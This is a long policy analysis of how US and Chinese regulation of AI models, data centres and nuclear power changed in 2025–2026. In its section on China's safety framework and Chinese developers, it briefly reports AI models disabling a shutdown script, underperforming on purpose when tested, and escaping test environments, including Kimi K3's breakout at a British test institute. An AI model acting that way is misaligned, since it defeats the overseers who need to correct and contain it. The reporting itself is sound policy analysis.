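None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats in January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he sees as critical for global competition and the stock market.

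States are still proposing new rules. California published recommendations for further safety legislation on November 18. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill he withdrew earlier in 2026, which would require safety protocols and incident reports.

### How much of the campaign was about a rival

The December order does not mention foreign supercomputers, and its complaint about a patchwork of state laws would make sense even if the United States had no rival. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, told the panel Keith covered that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could push some services out of a state. These costs are a real reason to want one national standard, but a weaker reason to override the frontier laws, because New York copied much of California's text and both states can let companies meet some duties by following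 an equivalent federal rule.

The choice of targets also fits an ideological motive better than a competitive one. Trump's order and the FTC's proposal both singled out Colorado's law on discrimination. An administration concerned mainly with the speed of frontier development would have had more reason to attack SB 53, which applies directly to the leading developers.

Trump may still believe the race argument. He used it when he withdrew the draft review order in May 2026, and nothing in his record suggests that he sees state regulation as harmless. But he did not persuade the Senate in 2025, and he could not give his agencies powers that Congress had withheld. The two states that weakened their laws did so under strong pressure from business.

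The order also barred White House advisers from proposing to override state laws on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. These state laws are the ones most likely to delay a supercomputer. To speed up construction, the administration relied mainly on changing federal environmental and nuclear rules.

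## United States: environmental and nuclear rules for data centres

An AI supercomputer can't start running until it has land, electricity and permits for any pollution it causes. Starting in May 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and license nuclear reactors faster, and the Energy Department cut many of its own safety requirements for test reactors. States and towns control most of the other approvals, and some tightened their rules.

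### The approvals for one large site

Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre on private farmland, with gas turbines to supplement the grid. It may need five approvals:

1. Permission to use the land. A city or county rezones the site or grants a special permit, usually after public hearings. This can take from a few months to more than a year.
2. A grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can cope, then builds whatever is missing. This often takes several years. In 2024 the utility Dominion warned large new customers in northern Virginia that they might wait up to seven.
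3. An air permit for the turbines and backup diesel generators. A state or local agency can approve a small source of pollution within months. For a major source, the Clean Air Act gives regulators a year from the complete application.
4. A water permit, if the work fills in wetlands or streams. The Army Corps of Engineers can clear minor damage in about 45 days under a general permit, but an individual permit takes much longer.
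5. A review under the National Environmental Policy Act, if the project depends on federal land, money or certain federal permits. Since 2023 the law has set a limit of one year for a short review and two years for a full one.

Some of these steps can run at the same time. The grid connection is often the slowest, so companies try to generate their own power. xAI installed gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis before it had an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025.

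*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that a typical large American data centre takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, compared with 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude earlier work to get land-use permission. OpenAI had power for the first phase of its Abilene data centre in only 13 months.

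### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years. In the United States it would be worth roughly $10 billion to its owner, and a one-year delay would cost about 5.5% of that, more than any other change they tested:

| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
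| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Equipment costs no longer deductible from tax upfront | $61 million |

The main reason is that a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a delay postpones that income. A delay also ties up money already spent on the building. The estimates rest on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact amounts.

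Delay costs developers about $1.5 million a day, which gives them a strong financial reason to lobby for faster permits regardless of what China does. The model compares ten countries, but China and Russia are not among them. In it, a year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, none of which Washington treats as an adversary.

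Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China. They recommend faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, but don't call for the whole AI industry to speed up. Their figures count only the owner's losses. The model leaves out the harm a review prevents for people who live nearby, so it can't show whether a review is worth the delay.

### Executive Order 14318 and environmental review

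Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, as well as the things they depend on, such as chips, gas turbines, pipelines and transmission lines. A project qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

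- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy selects it.

The order's definition of a data centre project already requires more than 100 megawatts, so every such project qualifies. The other conditions mainly matter for suppliers, such as transformer manufacturers.

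The order's main tool is the categorical exclusion, which exempts a type of project from detailed environmental review because it normally does no significant harm. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that might help data centres and directed them to work on new ones.

It also narrowed the kinds of federal support that trigger a review. A loan or grant doesn't count if the agency has little control over how the project uses it, and agencies must presume they have little control when federal support covers less than half of the project's cost. If a $2 billion data centre received $900 million in federal loans, for example, the loans would probably not trigger a review.

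The order also opened federal land to data centres and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits by changing its rules on air, water and toxic substances. For sites on federal land, wildlife officials would assess ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project.

These changes do little for the hypothetical data centre on farmland. If it has no federal money and needs no major federal permit, the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't apply to it, and the order can't rezone its land or move it up the queue for a grid connection. A change to the air rules could help it more, because almost every large data centre has generators.

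Trump also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on data centres. Biden had offered federal sites too, but expected developers to provide enough clean power for the data centres they built there. Both presidents wanted faster construction and differed mostly over the conditions for developers.

### Executive Order 14300 and the nuclear regulator

Nuclear reactors can run day and night without polluting the air, which suits data centres, but licensing a new one has usually taken several years. The job belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress set up as an independent agency. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which told the NRC to:

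- decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an old one running
- create a faster route for designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested
- reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation
- reduce its committee of outside safety experts to the minimum the law allows
- finish revising all its regulations by November 23, 2026.

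The NRC missed the last deadline. In March 2026 its officials still expected to meet it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the main rules on radiation, reactor licensing and very small reactors had slipped to January and February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the agency was getting closer to the 18-month target for licences but would take longer if safety required it (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

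The NRC completed several smaller changes that autumn. On October 22 it let companies reuse test data from Energy Department and Pentagon reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Critics feared this would weaken independent review, and the NRC added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

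The agency then put time limits on the hearings in which opponents can challenge a licence. The most complex cases must finish within 18 months, and others within 12 or six. Hearings used to wait for NRC staff to complete their technical review, but will now start soon after the agency accepts an objection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they can read the finished review. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers after public comment, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

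In November the NRC also issued a rule that narrows the work of its outside safety committee, which will no longer automatically review licence renewal applications. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

None of these changes lowers the safety standard a reactor must meet, but they could lower safety in practice if the NRC has less time and expertise to check that reactors meet it. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and was replacing them with interns and fellows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the White House must now approve the agency's rules, but Nieh rejected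 this.

### Radiation limits

The NRC bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. This assumption leads to the principle that doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The legal limit for a nuclear worker is 5,000 millirems a year. Under ALARA, a plant that expects a worker to receive 2,000 millirems must still reduce the dose if it reasonably can, for instance by adding shielding.

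Trump called both the linear model and the ALARA principle flawed and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the agency proposed to drop ALARA and have plants take set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. It kept the linear model because it had found no suitable alternative. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026), a commentary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accused the agency of only pretending to loosen its rules.

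The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed radiation rules that would keep its main dose limits but make some of them easier to exceed. In the agency's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), Nieh said that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". Under the full text, the NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, workers could exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed within a cap, and the agency could vary the public's limits case by case. The NRC also proposed higher dose limits for radioactive discharges, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

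The NRC expects the changes to save the whole industry $9.53 million a year, less than 2% of what a one-year delay would cost a single data centre in the Carnegie model. The saving could be larger for new reactors, since Nieh expects the rule to matter most to designers who are still deciding how much shielding to include. Even so, dropping ALARA does not look like an important step in an AI race.

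### The Energy Department's test reactors

The Energy Department loosened its rules much faster. It has long regulated its own research reactors without the NRC. In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump extended this arrangement to a pilot programme for private companies' test reactors outside the national laboratories. He wanted at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

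To meet that date, officials rewrote the department's safety orders in the autumn and winter of 2025 and shared them with the companies but not with the public. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, obtained over a dozen of them for the broadcaster NPR and found that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The changes included:

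| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | As low as reasonably achievable | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | One engineer responsible for each | Requirement removed |
| Protection of water supplies | Best available technology | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges to public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
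| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

The cuts to the security rules removed limits on guards' working hours and detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills. Officials also raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before the department must open an accident investigation.

The department replied that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security standards, but the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved". The department published the orders in February 2026, about a month after Brumfiel's report, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department could legally rewrite them without public comment because they are internal directives, not federal regulations.

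Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under Biden, agrees that ALARA deserves another look but called the environmental changes "very clearly a loosening". Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired, doubted that the cuts would save time, since companies may find it harder to comply with less explicit requirements.

In early 2026, the department proposed relaxing some worker safety standards for the reactors, such as those on welding and respirators. It also excluded new experimental reactors from the National Environmental Policy Act, under which it had typically published an assessment of the possible effects of a nuclear accident, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

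The programme met its July 4 deadline. Three of its reactors had reached criticality by then, as had a fourth from another of the department's programmes, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Aalo's reactor was the last of the four, and the company had broken ground only eight months earlier, whereas Huff said research reactors usually take at least two years to build. The looser rules may have sped up the work, but so may the priority the government gave the projects.

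No data centre can use this power yet. Aalo's test reactor ran at zero power, meaning it sustained a chain reaction but generated no electricity. The company wants to sell 10-megawatt reactors to data centres, and a 100-megawatt site would need ten of them. Aalo must first get the NRC's approval.

### AI, rivals and older aims

None of Trump's orders on reactors and data centres names China or any other rival country, and the rivalry they mention is mostly over nuclear technology. In Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), Trump called for reactors to power AI at military sites and national laboratories. The order's "adversaries" are countries that export and deploy advanced reactors rather than countries that build supercomputers.

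Executive Order 14300 mentions AI once, as one of several energy-intensive industries, and refers to energy dependence on "geopolitical rivals". The order on test reactors lists data centres among several uses for reactors, along with desalination and healthcare, and says the United States has lost the initiative in reactors to foreign nations. In the order on data centre permits, Trump wrote of moving the United States "further into the lead", which implies that it was already ahead.

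The NRC came closest to making the race argument with its radiation proposal, citing "global competition" in technologies such as AI as one reason for urgent action. But Trump had told the agency to reconsider those rules more than a year earlier, in an order that blamed bad science and excessive caution.

The nuclear industry's own aims explain much more. In 2017 the American Nuclear Society made the regulation of low-dose radiation one of its "grand challenges", as it recalled in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In July 2024 the NRC proposed some of the environmental exclusions that took effect in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026). The head of Constellation,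 the country's largest operator of nuclear plants, attended Trump's signing of the nuclear orders and complained about time wasted on permits, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

AI gave the nuclear industry rich customers and a stronger case for pursuing these older aims quickly. Data centres have raised demand for electricity, and Amazon, Google and Meta back the new reactors. American companies would need this power even without a Chinese competitor. Trump also declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, a week before the DeepSeek shock, and signed all these orders long before LineShine appeared. A general fear of China may have made officials more receptive to these changes, but no foreign supercomputer was part of the case for any of them.

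### Local opposition

The race argument does little to persuade people who live next to a proposed data centre and worry about noise, water and electricity bills. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre complex called Project Blue. The developer continued under county rules and switched to a design that uses much less water. In the same month a judge in Virginia cancelled the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for data centres in Prince William County, because the county hadn't given proper notice of a public hearing.

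In Chandler, another Arizona city, former senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for a data centre. She cited Trump's AI plan and warned the city that the federal government would soon override local decisions. The council rejected the project by 7 votes to 0 in December 2025.

States that want data centres have also added conditions. A Texas law passed in June 2025 requires new electricity customers that need at least 75 megawatts to pay at least $100,000 for a grid connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere. The grid operator can also make them cut their use in an emergency. The law is meant to protect other customers from blackouts and from paying for power lines that go unused. Texas remains one of the fastest places to build, so stricter rules need not cause much delay.

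Phillips-Robins and colleagues list political opposition, permitting rules and grid capacity as tightening constraints in the United States. A shorter federal review does little to help a company when the town opposes its site.

### Siting rules compared with model rules

Federal siting rules have clearly loosened more than federal rules on AI models, though there is no common unit for comparing them. Trump removed one set of reporting duties for models and later added voluntary checks. For test reactors, his administration removed binding protections against radiation, theft and pollution, and the NRC is still rewriting most of its regulations.

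One reason is that the United States had far more rules to loosen for reactors, which it has regulated since the 1950s, than for frontier models, which it had barely started to regulate. The president could also order the Energy Department to rewrite its own rules, whereas most binding rules on models come from the states. And a long wait for power is a much bigger burden on a developer than filing a safety report, so companies had a stronger reason to push for the change.

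The siting rules that delay most supercomputers have loosened less than others. A data centre due to open in 2027 will almost certainly run on grid power or gas, and its timetable will depend mainly on the utility, the air regulator and the local council.

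## China: the national computing network and the rules on models

China's government is connecting its AI data centres into one national network, and it expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. In 2023 the internet regulator softened a strict draft of its rules on generative AI before adopting them, but in 2026 the government published new guidance on AI risks and promised a comprehensive AI law while expanding its computing plans.

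### Eight hubs and a five-year plan

The network began with "East Data, West Computing", a programme that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched with other agencies in February 2022. Most demand for computing comes from eastern cities, but the west has cheaper land and more wind and solar power. The programme steers new data centres to eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Training AI models suits the west better than running payment systems does, because training doesn't require an immediate response to distant users. A national policy document calls for moving more of this work westward, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*.

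The programme started almost eight months before the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, and nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither event can have caused it, though both may help explain its later growth.

In April 2026 China's leaders made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes eight hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with power supply. By June China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity, 177% more than a year earlier, which implies about 790 exaflops in mid-2025. The numerical precision used to measure this capacity is unclear, but the growth rate is still informative if officials counted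 the same way in both years.

### The reported plan for 2 trillion yuan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years, or 2 trillion yuan in Virata's *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (2026). The Bloomberg report, which ran as The Spokesman-Review's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that:

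- state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres
- Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of the technology, such as AI chips
- the government would link the country's scattered centres by 2028
- most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds.

The same people warned that the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. Later official statements support the general direction but not all of these terms. On July 31 Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesperson, forecast the 4 trillion yuan of investment and said that the money for computing comes mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an integrated network in guidelines summarised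 in People's Daily's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). A communications roadmap of November 26 added a target for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

| Part of the plan | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One national computing network | Official: five-year plan and October guidelines |
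| 4 trillion yuan of investment by 2030, mostly from companies | Official forecast |
| 2 trillion yuan, mostly from the state | Unnamed sources |
| At least 80% Chinese technology | Unnamed sources |
| Linked centres by 2028 | Unnamed sources, though an industry ministry plan of May 2025 set the same year for connecting public computing centres |

Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, so it could be part of the 4 trillion yuan total.

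Both sums are modest by American standards. Bloomberg's $295 billion comes to $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $725 billion that leading American companies were budgeting for AI in 2026. The official forecast comes to about a sixth. Data centres cost less to build in China, so the gap in capacity should be somewhat smaller than the gap in spending.

### Scarce chips and idle machines

Because the plan favors Chinese technology, it depends on how many AI chips Chinese factories can produce. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that limited output could make the 2028 target harder to meet. Some of the shortage is China's own choice. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but none had shipped by June, which Bloomberg took as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in local hardware. In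 May, a Chinese security agency approved nine types of domestic AI chip for wider use.

China also has unused computing capacity. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese news outlets, reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build centres, often with the wrong equipment or too far from customers. That figure may not describe the centres opened since, but the problem still concerns the leadership. When Xi Jinping visited a hub in Inner Mongolia on October 16, 2026, he warned against disorderly expansion, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

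China can have a shortage and a surplus of computing power at the same time because a laboratory in Shenzhen can't use an idle chip in Gansu without a good connection to it. The network is meant to solve this. Liu Yunjie, a Chinese network scientist, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* that in tests, training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. If that holds for large models, China could get more from the chips it has. Liu called computing power a matter of national security, but he argued for better cables and software rather than fewer rules.

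Chinese officials also had less reason than American ones to loosen siting rules. Local governments control most of the land, many have courted data centres for years, and residents have few ways to block them. The government did ask for more on energy. In December 2023 it set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get over 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

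The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023. They covered systems that produce text, images and other content for the public. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures in July, and these took effect on August 15. The agencies had weakened most of the demanding provisions:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures |
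|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
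| Security assessment and registration | All public services | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real identities | Required | General requirement dropped |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fines |
| "Core socialist values" | Required | Required |

No company could have guaranteed that all its training data was true, as the draft required, because developers train large models on trillions of words, including novels, jokes and mistakes. The final version requires companies only to make an effort to keep the data accurate. The change to security assessments made less difference, since any popular chatbot can influence public opinion and so still needs an assessment.

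As well as regulating models, the final measures encouraged companies to share computing resources and called for public platforms for training data.

### Why the regulator softened its draft

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China's AI rules are much friendlier to industry than they look. She says they mostly signal support for growth and give the public little protection. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with resources and buys their products, so it has reasons to regulate them leniently. Zhang also links this leniency to a weak economy and the technological contest with the United States.

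Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts more weight on the contest between the United States and China. He argues that officials and companies in both countries invoke it to limit regulation. But he also cites Zhang's earlier argument that China's crackdown on internet platforms pushed big companies towards core technologies, including AI. If she is right, Chinese officials have used both strict and lenient regulation to compete.

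The answers to the five questions suggest that China softened its rules in 2023 for a mix of reasons. The foreign advance that worried people was ChatGPT, a private company's product, and no foreign supercomputer seems to have played a part. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China and how Chinese developers could compete with the United States.

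The rule that was softened was still a draft. Even the softened measures added to China's existing, narrower rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, so the law was stricter than it had been the year before.

The timing also complicates the argument that rivalry led the CAC to soften its rules between April and July. ChatGPT came out before both the strict draft and the softer measures, so alarm about it can't by itself explain the change. An event closer to the change was the Politburo meeting of April 28, 2023, 17 days after the CAC published its draft. The Politburo, the party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of general AI and an "innovation ecosystem" as well as to risks.

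The measures name no rival country. The change has strong domestic explanations. China's recovery from its Covid restrictions was faltering, and official youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government was winding down its crackdown on technology companies. The NDRC and the ministries for science and industry, whose job is largely to promote growth, had joined the CAC in issuing the rules. Parts of the draft were also unworkable.

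Rivalry with the United States probably contributed to the softer text, because catching up was one reason Chinese leaders wanted a strong AI industry. But the slow economy and the draft's defects would most likely have softened it anyway. The party kept almost all of its control over content, so any pressure for growth had a clear limit.

### A general law postponed

The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan without giving a public reason. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, described the strategy at the time as adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. The government also kept adding narrower rules, so the delay hardly loosened regulation. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*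 calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators deal with one technology or use at a time and can revise each rule as the technology changes.

Generative AI services offered to the public that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more and check that at least 90% of its answers were acceptable. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and data hidden in the file.

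Registration is stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, because a Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the public market by refusing to register it. But the tests focus on a model's answers, including whether they respect the Communist Party's values, and a model could pass them all and still be good at hacking into power stations.

In 2026 the government added rules on AI companions, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the regulation still encouraged the AI companion business in principle.

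### Loss of control enters the guidance

On September 14, 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, as it did the 2024 and 2025 versions, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework classifies risks and recommends responses but creates no legal duties.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls innovation the "first priority" and says that AI must always remain under human control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. It also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast it does so.

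The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces these fears to the 2024 version, which said future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in that version about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The 2026 text gives more space to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An annex recommends giving each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve its riskiest actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

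The framework also treats American policy as a safety risk. Its section on computing facilities says that some countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials see those controls as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival.

Officials admit that practice lags behind the guidance. In state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said China urgently needed regular, professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

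Stricter duties may follow. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which the head of Concordia AI expects to be the world's first.

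### The promised AI law

The idea of a general AI law returned in 2026. In March the justice minister said work on AI legislation would speed up. On July 31 Jiang Yi of the NDRC promised faster progress on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). He spoke at the press conference where he forecast 4 trillion yuan for computing.

On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, together with laws on data, computing, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards would cover AI systems from development through use. China still had no national law devoted to AI (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

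Wang also said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But companies would get transition periods, and regulators would set up sandboxes where firms can test new products under supervision and correct mistakes, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. There is no draft yet, so it is unclear whether the disclosure duty will be strict or whether the law will require dangerous-capability tests.

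### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1%) had results published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a specific matter such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model.

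The count probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. According to Arab48's summary in Arabic (2026), SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, it gets credit for one model out of eight. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% figure can't show how far behind them the Chinese companies are.

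In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek an F. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F, so nationality doesn't explain everything. In the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had praised several practices that Chinese law requires and noted the law's binding duties on labelling and incident reporting.

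Chinese companies became more open in the autumn of 2026. The columnist Thorbecke lists these examples:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese company to include independent tests of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
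- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Some of these steps reduced performance. Tencent removed material on offensive hacking techniques from Hy4's training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Hy4 came out on November 4, one day after Wang's announcement, so the announcement can't have prompted a change to the training data. The series of incidents that summer and autumn is a more likely cause. In August, for example, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

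### Why policy tightened in 2026

China moved towards stricter rules on models in the same year that it expanded its computing plans. Its computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, but American companies were spending far more. If a rival's computing power reliably led governments to loosen safety rules, as in the race argument, China would have had a strong reason to loosen its own, yet it moved in the opposite direction.

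The rules have changed less than the announcements suggest. By early December China had issued a voluntary framework and guidelines on agents, and had promised a mandatory standard and a law. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules still mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess frontier models according to their capabilities.

The order of events suggests that changes in the technology shifted Beijing's thinking on AI safety. In late 2025, a major think tank with ties to the state ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The guidelines on agents followed in May, before Bloomberg's report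 on the data centre plan. Also in May, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing's thinking had changed largely because the technology had.

Chinese officials cited American AI as a reason for more security. On September 13 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Two days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked about warnings from the American AI industry, called for stronger safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China was also preparing for talks with the United States, where a new framework would help it look responsible.

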